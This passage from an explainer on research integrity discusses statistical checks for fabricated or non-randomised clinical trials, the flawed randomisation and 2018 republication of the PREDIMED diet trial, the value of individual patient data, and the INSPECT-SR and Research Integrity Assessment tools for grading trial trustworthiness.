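A modest correlation accounts for the excess of trials whose groups are too alike. The excess of trials whose groups differ too much remains even with an unrealistically high correlation, so something else must contribute to it. Klang and Olsson conclude that it indicates problems with randomisation. That may be partly right, but they accepted trials with any method of randomisation. If some of those trials randomised whole clinics or villages, their groups would differ more than the formula allows even if nothing had gone wrong. Klang and Olsson also say that the method can't identify the cause of an extreme result.

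The same base-rate problem arises here as with the performer's coin. Suppose 2% of trials are fabricated, the check flags 30% of those, and misprints, correlations and luck cause it to flag 5% of honest trials. Then only about one flagged trial in nine is fabricated. (These three figures are assumed.)

Passing the check doesn't show that a trial is genuine either, because someone who fabricated both groups' data with a random number generator would easily pass. Levayer and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, found no sign of widespread non-random allocation in trials of spinal treatments and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a 2025 reply, calls it unwise to infer the presence or absence of fraud from published tables.

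### Households and clinics in PREDIMED

PREDIMED tested the Mediterranean diet in 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease. One group received free olive oil, another received free nuts, and the control group received advice to eat less fat. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the main result in 2013. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred at 0.70 times the control rate with olive oil (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92) and 0.72 times with nuts (0.54 to 0.96).

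Carlisle's 2017 survey flagged the trial because its baseline differences were too improbable under random allocation. The investigators checked their records and found that they had not randomised everyone individually. Staff had given 425 people the same diet as a household member who had already joined. At one of the 11 sites, a researcher had given everyone at the same clinic the same diet. The *New York Times* reported that participants there had complained about neighbours getting free olive oil when they did not. The investigators also had doubts about how a second site had used its randomisation tables.

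Nobody has to invent a patient for such allocation to produce an improbable table. People who share a kitchen or a village resemble each other, so 40 patients from one clinic provide less information than 40 separate draws. If 5% of the variation in some characteristic lies between clinics, assigning clinics of 40 people as units multiplies the variance of the difference between groups by

$$1+(40-1)\times0.05=2.95$$

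About one baseline comparison in four would then have a p-value below 0.05 under the usual formula, instead of one in twenty.

The investigators retracted the paper in June 2018 and published a new version the same day. After they adjusted for the faulty allocation, the ratios were 0.69 (0.53 to 0.91) with olive oil and 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) with nuts. The ratios were similar when the investigators left out 1,588 people whose allocation they knew or suspected had departed from the plan. The conclusion changed most. The investigators had first written that the diet "reduced" the incidence of cardiovascular events, but in the new version they wrote only that the incidence was lower among people assigned to it.

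That more cautious wording is appropriate because the trial can no longer rely on random allocation alone to exclude differences between the groups, although the stable figures make it unlikely that the known errors produced the benefit. *Mediterranean-Style Diet for the Primary and Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, a Cochrane review, rates the evidence for a reduction in strokes as moderate quality (0.60, 0.45 to 0.80) and finds no effect on deaths from all causes (1.0, 0.81 to 1.24). *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease* is more favourable, arguing that newer evidence has answered the critics of the diet trials.

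### What patients' individual records add

Lawrence and Brown needed *individual patient data*, with a row for each participant, to discover that Elgazzar's patient records were copies of one another. A baseline table would not have shown this. Individual data let a checker look for repeated rows, impossible dates and totals that disagree with the paper. For example, Brown calculated an average age of 47.5 for one group, but the preprint reported 56.7.

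In 2021, Carlisle compared trials with and without spreadsheets of individual patient data, using 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with spreadsheets contained false data, against 2% of the other 373. The comparison is confounded because the journal at first asked for spreadsheets mainly when something looked wrong, and later asked for them routinely from certain countries. But he could not have found copied rows without the spreadsheets, so access to them explains at least some of the gap.

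Spreadsheets can be fabricated too, so rows that look genuine don't prove that a patient existed. Hospital records and consent forms are better evidence, but usually only official investigators can see them.

### Grading doubt without alleging fraud

Someone combining trials must decide what to do with a suspicious one long before any investigation ends. In *INSPECT-SR*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) offer a tool for this decision. Its 21 checks cover problems such as retractions, late registration, implausible recruitment and impossible numbers. For example, 20 patients can't have an average of 2.33 children, because the total would be 46.6.

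Reviewers use the answers to rate a trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend excluding trials with serious concerns, and calculating the result with and without trials that raise some concerns. They stress that a concern is not an accusation of misconduct, since an honest error can make a trial just as unreliable. Reviewers need to decide only whether the figures are reliable, which is much easier than finding out who altered them and why.

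Ordinary quality ratings are a poor substitute for trustworthiness checks. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (2024), an earlier stage of the same project, found no relationship between trustworthiness concerns and the usual ratings of bias. A fabricated trial can rate well because a forger can describe perfect randomisation and blinding.

Forty people tested a draft of the INSPECT-SR tool, taking a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their own judgements were reasonable. This shows that the tool is usable, but it doesn't show that its verdicts are correct. Its accuracy is hard to measure because nobody has a reliable list of fabricated trials. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions as the standard, since journals retract papers slowly and inconsistently.

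There is more evidence on a similar tool, the Research Integrity Assessment, which Popp and colleagues had used for Cochrane's ivermectin review. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied it to 206 COVID-19 trials:

| Verdict | Trials |
|---|---|
| No concern | 57 (28%) |
| Awaiting classification | 79 (38%) |
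| Excluded over integrity concerns | 59 (29%) |
| Not actually randomised | 11 (5%) |

Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Weibel and colleagues sent 165 queries to trial authors and received 35 replies. When the meta-analyses were restricted to trials that passed the checks, they lost a median of 60% of their trials and their estimates often became less precise, but the direction of the effect seldom changed.

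The most common reason for exclusion was late or missing registration. Registration makes selective reporting easier to detect, but its absence is weak evidence that researchers invented patients. A strict rule can therefore discard many honest trials along with a few fabricated ones. Under INSPECT-SR, a single failed check doesn't automatically mean serious concerns, so reviewers rely more on judgement and have more room to disagree.

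A published list of checks could also help forgers avoid them. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the tool to catch and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, because many fabricators have assumed that nobody would check their data. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well it would detect fakes produced with a language model.
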